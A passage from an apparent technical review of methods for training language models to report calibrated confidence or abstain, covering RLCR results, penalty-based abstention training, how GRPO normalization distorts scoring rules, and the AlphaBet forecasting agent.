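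| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA, all evidence present | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA, some evidence removed | 46.0% | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
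| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The accuracy differences on HotpotQA are well within the margins of error, which are about three points with all the evidence present and four with some removed. He and colleagues trained newer models with RLCR and found somewhat larger losses on HotpotQA, from 69.5% to 66.3% for a small Qwen3 model and from 68.9% to 66.2% for a larger one. Across all eight of their benchmarks, however, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for the small model and rose by 0.3 for the larger one. (A later section covers stronger evidence that RLCR can reduce accuracy.)

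The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 makes the improvement look larger than it is. When all the evidence is present, a model that reported 62% for every answer would also have an ECE of about zero. Its Brier loss would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for correctness-only training. Most of RLCR's gain therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

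RLCR did better at this second task when some evidence was missing. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 when all the evidence was present. Its Brier loss was 0.19, compared with 0.247 for always reporting the best constant probability. This suggests the model learned to lower its confidence when it lacked the paragraphs it needed.

MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That figure matches the result on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar datasets the error fell by only about half. The article also reports that RLCR outperformed separate classifiers trained to predict whether an answer was right. On HotpotQA it did so slightly. On mathematics, the best classifiers had the same ECE of 0.10 and a clearly better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), though they require running a second large model.

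### Unfamiliar questions and the supervised warm-up

The averages for unfamiliar datasets combine overconfidence on some with underconfidence on others. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got only 12.1% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions right and was mostly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34, though this was far better than the correctness-only model's 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was right 91.3% of the time, but its ECE was 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, because only 8.7% of the answers were wrong, so the model was mostly underconfident. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 there because it was almost always confident and almost always right.

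Nearly all of RLCR's 2.3-point accuracy advantage on the six unfamiliar datasets came from two sets of mathematics problems. After training on mathematics, RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions than correctness-only training. The results therefore don't show a consistent effect on accuracy outside the training data.

The mathematics model's analyses were often generic, so Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up before RL. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, critique 500 of the untrained model's solutions, then trained the model to imitate those critiques. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

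They first suspected that the warm-up had caused the model to lose knowledge. But they read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. The behaviour resembles the deliberately wrong answers that a calibration reward can encourage, but such answers don't increase the reward at k = 1. The model more likely learned the habit from thousands of numerical answers.

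### Did the reward change the reasoning?

On HotpotQA, RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 after correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues tested both models with and without the uncertainty analysis, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the longer response format.

| Training reward | Analysis at test time | Tokens | Accuracy | ECE |
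|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

Most of the extra length came from the prompt's request for an analysis. With that request, the correctness-only model wrote nearly as much as the RLCR model, but its calibration hardly improved. Without the analysis, the RLCR model kept about four-fifths of its reduction in ECE. The same was true on the six unfamiliar datasets, where its ECE was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it.

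So the reward mainly changed how the model turned its reasoning into a confidence score. The analysis comes after the answer, so it can improve the score without changing the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needed to write analyses during training, because the RLCR model in both rows was trained with them.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained one set of classifiers to predict correctness from the correctness-only model's responses, and another from RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR responses, but the two kinds of classifier performed about equally at 7 billion parameters. This suggests the analysis makes signs of error easier to spot but adds little that a larger model couldn't find in the solution itself. However, the two models wrote different solutions,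 so the small classifiers' advantage may not come only from the analysis.

The reasoning before the answer can differ too. One published example asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the supporting paragraphs removed. The correctness-only model asserts that Sernas was American. The RLCR model notes that he appeared in French and Italian films, answers "French", and gives 40% confidence because none of the remaining paragraphs states his nationality. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model's inference is better and its confidence more honest, but this is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

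### When training doesn't reach the optimum

With Qwen3-8B, Damani and colleagues got a much smaller improvement on HotpotQA. ECE was 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after correctness-only training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, but average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned, so a more careful attempt might have worked.

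Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation. RL learns only from responses the model produces, and they prove that the training signal for a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Before RL, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

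For example, suppose a model reports 60% in 1% of its responses to a question and 90% in the rest. If training compares 32 responses at a time, there is a 72% chance that none of them reports 60%. The group then provides no evidence that 60% would receive a higher reward, even if the calibration reward is multiplied by ten.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had adjusted its general level of confidence without learning to recognise hard questions. To fix this, they fine-tuned the model before RL on responses whose confidences were spread evenly across the range, which improved both ECE and AUROC for five RL methods and kept accuracy similar.

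The reward also gives a model little incentive to distinguish between nearby probabilities, because rounding its confidence to the nearest tenth lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0025. In experiments by He and colleagues, the RLCR model stated only multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed more decimal places.

### Several answers and their confidences

Damani and colleagues also sampled several RLCR responses to each question and took a vote weighted by stated confidence, which was more accurate than an unweighted vote. But the confidences were sometimes inconsistent across responses. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in different answers should add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it. RLCR scores each response separately, so the reward doesn't directly penalise a model for being 70% sure of one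 answer in one response and 60% sure of another in the next.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, several of the same researchers train Qwen3-8B to give K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

Σ yᵢ − (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

The formula counts the correct answers but averages the calibration errors over all K answers, so each answer's calibration error has a weight of 1/K. The main experiments use three answers, which makes this weight a third of the one in ordinary RLCR.

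On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the new method covered more of them than three separate RLCR responses did (0.77 against 0.65) and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks, first-answer accuracy improved from 27% to 48%.

The first answer's confidence was well calibrated on the medical dataset, with an ECE of 0.01. But on HotpotQA questions with evidence removed, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so their confidences should have added up to less than 0.3 on average, but they tended to add up to 1. Training penalised sums above 1, but only the calibration term discouraged a sum of 1 when the right answer was probably missing.

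The researchers attribute this to a habit the model had before RL and didn't explore enough during training to break. The lower calibration weight may also have contributed. If the first answer has a 19% chance of being right, reporting 50% instead of 19% reduces the expected reward by 0.096 under ordinary RLCR but by only 0.032 with three answers. Raising the weight would help only if the model sometimes tried lower totals.

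## Penalties for wrong answers and the option to abstain

RLCR asks a model for a number beside every answer. A coarser reward for honesty gives the model only two choices, to answer or to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with belief p that answers then expects

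p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = **(p − t)/(1 − t)**

This is positive only if p is above t, so the model does best to answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A model that believes its answer has a 0.8 probability of being correct should answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9. Both choices are equally honest, because "I don't know" means only that the model's probability p is below the threshold t. Raising the penalty raises this threshold, whereas raising the scale β would multiply all three scores without changing it.

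Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing wrong answers to a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Their 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed also stating the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in an exam and abstain where errors do more harm. They propose this for benchmarks, but the same scores can serve as a training reward.

### Averaging over thresholds

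A single penalty reveals only whether p is above t. To learn p itself, a developer can have the model state a probability r, then let a program answer at every threshold below r and abstain at the rest. If threshold t gets weight w(t), the total rewards are

right answer: ∫₀ʳ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ʳ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Raising r slightly adds one more threshold at which the program answers, and that threshold is worth w(r)(p − r)/(1 − r) on average. The gain is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so the best report is r = p. Tan and colleagues prove that every positive, continuous weighting gives a strictly proper rule, provided that the first integral is finite. They also prove that a deliberately wrong answer never pays under such a rule. (In the combined reward y − k(r − y)², it can pay once k exceeds 1.)

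Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use this averaging to derive two familiar rewards, shown in the first and last rows below. Tan and colleagues tested the reward in the middle row.

| Weight w(t) | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 1 − (1 − r)² | −r² |
| 1 | r | r + ln(1 − r) |
| 1/t, for t above a small cutoff | ln r + a constant | ln(1 − r) + a constant |

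The first row is the RLCR reward, as in He and colleagues' average over users, and the last is the logarithmic rule. The curvature of the expected score at p is w(p)/(1 − p), so choosing the weight on each penalty is equivalent to choosing the shape of the scoring rule. A fixed penalty of 9 puts all the weight at t = 0.9, so the expected score has a kink there, like the V-shaped rule's kink at the prior, and no curvature elsewhere.

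### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model with each of several penalties for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. For mathematics, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset and tested it on 2,538 others. For medicine, they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice exam questions and tested it on 4,183.

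| Penalty (threshold) | Maths: right | Wrong | Abstained | Medicine: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 (0.50) | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 (0.67) | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 (0.83) | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 (0.91) | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | – | – | 99.6% |

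On mathematics, a penalty of 1 removes 5.2 points of errors and only 0.9 points of right answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of errors but also 19 points of right answers, or about 7.6 right answers for each error avoided. That is worthwhile for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not for someone who puts the ratio below about 7.6.

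Over the same range of penalties, the medical model stopped answering much sooner because it could answer fewer questions correctly. At a penalty of 5, 87% of the answers it gave were right. A penalty of 10 requires a 91% chance of being right, and very few of the model's answers were that reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty suitable for one subject will suit another without checking how often the model can meet the threshold.

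Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 84% right and 15% wrong. At a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At a penalty of 10, it got fewer than 1% wrong, and at 20 it abstained on everything.

### Honest or only silent?

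Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether a penalty makes a model abstain mainly on hard questions or on easy and hard ones alike. They took the problems on which each model mostly abstained and measured the no-penalty model's accuracy on them. On mathematics, the model trained at a penalty of 1 mostly abstained on 154 problems. The no-penalty model got only 34% of these right, against 88.5% overall, so the penalized model tended to abstain on harder problems.

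At a penalty of 10, the model mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the no-penalty model got 75% of them right. Abstaining is still the better choice on average, since 75% is below the 91% threshold. But a user who reads "I don't know" and hasn't been told about the penalty would be unlikely to guess that the model had about a three-in-four chance of answering correctly. The large penalty cut errors but also made the model's reports less informative.

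Some abstentions were wrong even given the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained especially often. The model trained without a penalty solved three of them in at least 98% of attempts, well above the threshold for answering, yet the penalized model abstained on these 69% to 78% of the time. The no-penalty model solved the other two about 86% and 88% of the time, so abstaining on them was correct. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

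The reasoning before the abstentions suggests that the penalty also changed how long the model kept trying. In one case, the model trained with a penalty of 10 followed the same steps as a successful solution but gave up just before the end. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% mentioned time or effort, and only 14% followed a logical impasse.

The experiment's length limit probably accounts for part of this. Before training, about 90% of the model's responses to hard puzzles hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. A response that ran over received the full penalty for a wrong answer plus half that penalty again, so at a penalty of 10 it lost 15 points, while giving up lost none. The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish in time. A larger penalty therefore encouraged the model to stop early as well as to admit doubt.

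### Whether the model stops learning hard problems

A large penalty can remove the incentive to improve on hard problems. Suppose a model's chance of solving one rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Under RLCR, its expected reward rises from 0.09 to 0.64. With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, the model should abstain at both levels, so it gains no reward from improving until its chance of success passes 0.91.

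A model trained with RL also has to attempt problems to learn from them. Mohamadi and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem. If a model abstains 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight responses are abstentions, so they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. When the model tries a problem it has an even chance of solving, the average reward at a penalty of 10 is −4.5, which discourages further attempts.

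The puzzle runs fit this account. At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. At a penalty of 20, abstention on the easy puzzles did not come back down.

Models trained with a small penalty for wrong answers seem to keep their ability to solve hard problems. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the penalty-1 model each puzzle again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The no-penalty model reached about 88% with majority voting. Repeated asking also brought back some errors. Abstentions fell to 0.5%, and the remaining 7% of responses were wrong or unusable.

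It is less clear how a penalty of 10 affects ability. Researchers could test this directly by removing the option to abstain after training and comparing accuracy on the hard problems. Until someone does that, it is probably safer to train for correctness first and raise the penalty once the model can solve a fair share of the problems. The mathematics and medical models had a short warm-up of this kind, without an error penalty, to teach them the answer format.

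### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so both groups tried training one model and stating the penalty in the prompt, but this worked poorly. In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed the abstention rate by 8 points, whereas the rate differed by 34 points between the separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties used in its training.

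Wu and colleagues drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each question. Their model's refusal rate barely changed with t, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They attribute this to noisy training. The size of the penalty, t/(1 − t), may also have contributed. Its average over that range is infinite, so a model that ignores the stated threshold would do best by never answering.

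They had more success when they trained the model to state a confidence, using the averaged rewards above, and applied the user's threshold afterwards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and measured how much abstaining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, compared with answering every question. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of that improvement was 0.806, against 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The small model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5, because each model's improvement is measured against its own baseline ratio.

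Wu and colleagues also had the model mark individual steps of a solution as uncertain. The improvement there was smaller, 0.183, against 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which were nothing like its training data, the model's calibration error was on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Grok 4's, although it knew far fewer of the answers. (Tan and colleagues cite a second 2026 paper, also under the name Wu, that proves a whole family of such rewards proper.)

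In principle, then, one model with calibrated confidence can replace the whole set. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training an RLCR model on the same mathematics problems and having it abstain whenever its confidence was below the threshold.

| Penalty | RLCR with a threshold: right / wrong | Model trained at that penalty: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% |
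| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% |

The separately trained models did better at every penalty above zero, and much better at 10. But the RLCR model's results at penalties of 2 and 5 are almost identical, so it rarely stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. If it also rounded to the nearest tenth, as the RLCR model in He and colleagues' experiments did, every answer it rated at 90% would fall just below the 91% cutoff for a penalty of 10. Some of the gap at that penalty may come from rounding, which a slightly lower cutoff could fix.

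### Errors and abstentions in frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They report each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, from which the error and abstention rates can be calculated. The last column shows the score when the prompt stated the scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1, rule unstated | Rule stated |
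|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues had found that 11 mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded even less to penalties. None abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although the prompt offered the option and included penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. On harder graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. Their conclusion that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none looks too strong given how the newer models behaved.

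Results from two smaller OpenAI models show that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had declined, which added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. It had only about a 9% chance of being right on those questions, so abstaining was honest at any of the three thresholds.

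Benchmarks that count only right answers also discourage methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

More knowledge doesn't necessarily lead a model to abstain more. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had a record 57% accuracy on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of all questions wrong and abstained on about 5%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would average about 0.19 per question. With a penalty of 3, its average would be below zero, the score for abstaining on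 every question.

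## How GRPO and KL penalties change the reward's effective strength

When Wu et al. stated a different threshold in each prompt, their model refused about equally often at every threshold. He et al. trace much of this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO, which removes most of the difference between small and large penalties before the model can learn from it. The same step removes the scale β from a scoring rule, and in forecasting it can change which report is best.

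### What GRPO does to a reward

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one a reward R. It then converts the rewards to advantages:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages stay the same if a developer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by a positive number. So β = 0.01 and β = 100 give the same training signal. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the deviation, but this matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

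The size of the penalty for wrong answers can cancel out in the same way. In a group with six right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

In a group of two, GRPO preserves only the order of the rewards. A right answer then beats an abstention by the same margin as a wrong answer loses to one, so the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. A penalty of 9 for wrong answers, which should raise that threshold to 0.9, has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Larger groups preserve some of the penalty's size if they contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

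To fix this, they subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, large penalties could dominate training, so the researchers also multiply all three scores by a factor that shrinks as the threshold t rises. By the end of training this factor is 1 − t, which at t = 0.9 reduces the penalty from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1. This scaling doesn't change the threshold because the ratio of penalty to reward stays the same.

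With these changes, one 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated threshold. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required at the highest threshold.

### What happens to the calibration weight

In the combined reward y − k(r − y)², the calibration weight k keeps more of its effect after the division than β does, because k sets the ratio between two parts of the reward. This is true only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If every answer in a group is right, only the calibration term varies, and the division scales that variation to the same size whatever k is.

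At k = 0.01, two correct answers with reported probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 receive rewards of 0.9996 and 0.9999. In a group of two, GRPO scales their advantages to −1 and 1, as far apart as those of a wrong answer and a correct one. Lowering k to protect accuracy therefore doesn't weaken the training pressure on reported probabilities for questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

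This problem is easy to miss in ordinary training for correctness, where rewards are often 0 or 1, but adding a calibration term makes the reward continuous. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, but that removing the division helped when rewards were continuous and noisy, because the division magnifies tiny differences between responses.

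Even with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). At a success rate of a, the weight on an improvement is proportional to 1/√(a(1 − a)), which is five times as large at 99% as at 50%.

Subtracting the mean is usually harmless, but it can weaken a reward that compares responses with each other. A developer might want such a reward because models trained with RLCR could give competing answers confidences that added up to more than 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a symmetric bonus or penalty for pairs of responses has no effect in groups of two. It keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four, and less than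 half in groups of any size. If the term is purely symmetric and the group has more than two responses, the developer can correct this by raising the term's weight.

### Why normalized forecasts become extreme

Forecasting is especially vulnerable because GRPO scores every report in a group against the same event. Suppose a model believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and a group has two reports, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores higher and gets an advantage of 1, while 0.8 gets −1. If it doesn't happen, the advantages are reversed. The higher report gets the positive advantage 80% of the time, and always by the same margin, so training favours it. A proper scoring rule would make the rare loss large enough to outweigh the frequent small gains, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gains and losses equal in size.

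Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, work out the effect for larger groups. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the deviation if it doesn't. GRPO divides by σ₁ in one case and σ₀ in the other, which weights the two outcomes differently. The report that training favours is then approximately

**r = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)**

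A class weight of w = σ₀/σ₁ would cause the same distortion in the pneumonia classifier. If σ₁ is half of σ₀, the odds for a belief of 0.8 double from 4 to 8, and training moves the report towards 8/9, or about 0.89.

The target then moves further away. When reports cluster around r, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about r/(1 − r). It is 2 when the reports are near 0.67, which gives the target of 0.89. Once they reach 0.89, the ratio is 8 and the new target is 0.97. Bereket and Leskovec call this a positive feedback loop. They also found that the distortion is small when reports are spread evenly over the whole range, so a model can start training with nearly correct incentives and lose them as its reports converge.

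They checked the Brier rule as well as the logarithmic one and saw the same pattern, but left a general proof for later. For reports that cluster closely, a short calculation covers every smooth proper rule. Near r, such a rule's score rises at a rate of (1 − r)φ″(r) if the event happens and falls at a rate of rφ″(r) if it doesn't, where φ is the expected score of an honest report. Dividing by the deviations turns both rates into the same number, so the average push on the report is proportional to

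p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The push is upward whenever p is above 0.5, regardless of the current reports. The improper linear score from the first section, which gives r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, has the same slope. The division therefore removes the rule's curvature as well as its scale, and switching from the Brier rule to the logarithmic one wouldn't help.

This distortion is less of a problem when training on questions with known answers, because each response in a group gives its own answer. In a large group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO divides all the rewards by the same standard deviation, so it doesn't weight one outcome more than the other. The distortion returns when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

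### Coin-flip categories and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They put 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of a yes, and drew the answers at random. In place of a language model, they used a table that produced a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. They rewarded it with the logarithmic rule.

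In the second experiment, which used real biological data, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The researchers held back some genes for testing. They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and two other RL algorithms, RLOO and PPO, that don't divide by it.

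| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, artificial data | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it, as calculated above. A category with a 55% chance of a yes got the same report as one with a 95% chance, which explains the lower AUROC. Accuracy does not reflect this problem because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a report falls. All four algorithms had an accuracy of 0.75 on the artificial data and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR task.

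The researchers also ruled out clipping as an explanation. GRPO and PPO use clipping to limit how far one update can move the model, but changing the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.001 made almost no difference.

The CRISPR result for GRPO is somewhat worse than a careful developer would get. The model's validation score began to fall early in training, but the researchers kept going to see where it would end up. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but it would also have stopped whatever the model was still learning.

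### AlphaBet, a forecaster that searches first

In both of those experiments, the model could not look anything up. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that gathers its own evidence. The agent, AlphaBet, is a version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. For each question, it searches a news archive, reads the articles it selects, optionally runs calculations, and reports a probability for each possible outcome.

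Ye and colleagues used GRPO without the division to train an agent to forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecast each event on several dates before it was settled, using only articles published by each date. The reward for each forecast was its negative Brier loss, with deductions for badly formatted output.

They tested it on 230 later events, from March to May 2026. Training lowered the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. (This version of the Brier loss sums over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so the figures aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.) Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. The market's forecasts were still better. On a geometric average, AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the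 probability that the market did.

Unlike the forecaster who buys samples, AlphaBet loses no reward by searching, up to a limit of 200 tool calls per forecast. So in theory, even a small β would encourage any search that might help.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's avoidable loss into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the relevant evidence in the archive. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that differs from the one supported by the evidence the forecaster found. Under a proper scoring rule, the two gaps on average add up to the whole avoidable loss.

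Suppose the articles an agent has read support a probability of 0.7. Everything in the archive together would support either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances, but the agent hasn't read enough to know which. It reports 0.8. For a yes-or-no event under the single-outcome Brier rule, the gaps are

- information gap: 0.2² = 0.04
- reporting gap: (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01

The total is 0.05, which is also the average of the squared distances from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.8 to 0.5. Multiplying the rule by β multiplies both gaps by β, so a larger β doesn't by itself favour better search over better reporting.

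Despite its name, the reporting gap compares the model's report with what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same articles, rather than with the model's own belief. A model that misreads an article and honestly reports its mistaken conclusion has a reporting gap, and so does a model that reads correctly and exaggerates. A smaller gap can therefore come from better reasoning, more truthful reporting or both.

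To measure how much each gap contributed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found. They then had four models that couldn't search make forecasts from each set. In the table below, differences along a row show the value of better articles, and differences down a column show the value of a better reader.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles the untrained model found | Articles AlphaBet found |
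|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

(Brier loss; lower is better.)

AlphaBet's articles reduced the loss for all four readers by 0.011 to 0.016, so they weren't useful only to models that forecast like AlphaBet. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet reduced the loss by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement in this test came from what the model did with the articles. More than half of that 0.06 reduction remained when there were no articles. Without articles, the untrained model's forecasts were worse than equal probabilities, so AlphaBet probably learned, in part, to be less confident when it had little information.

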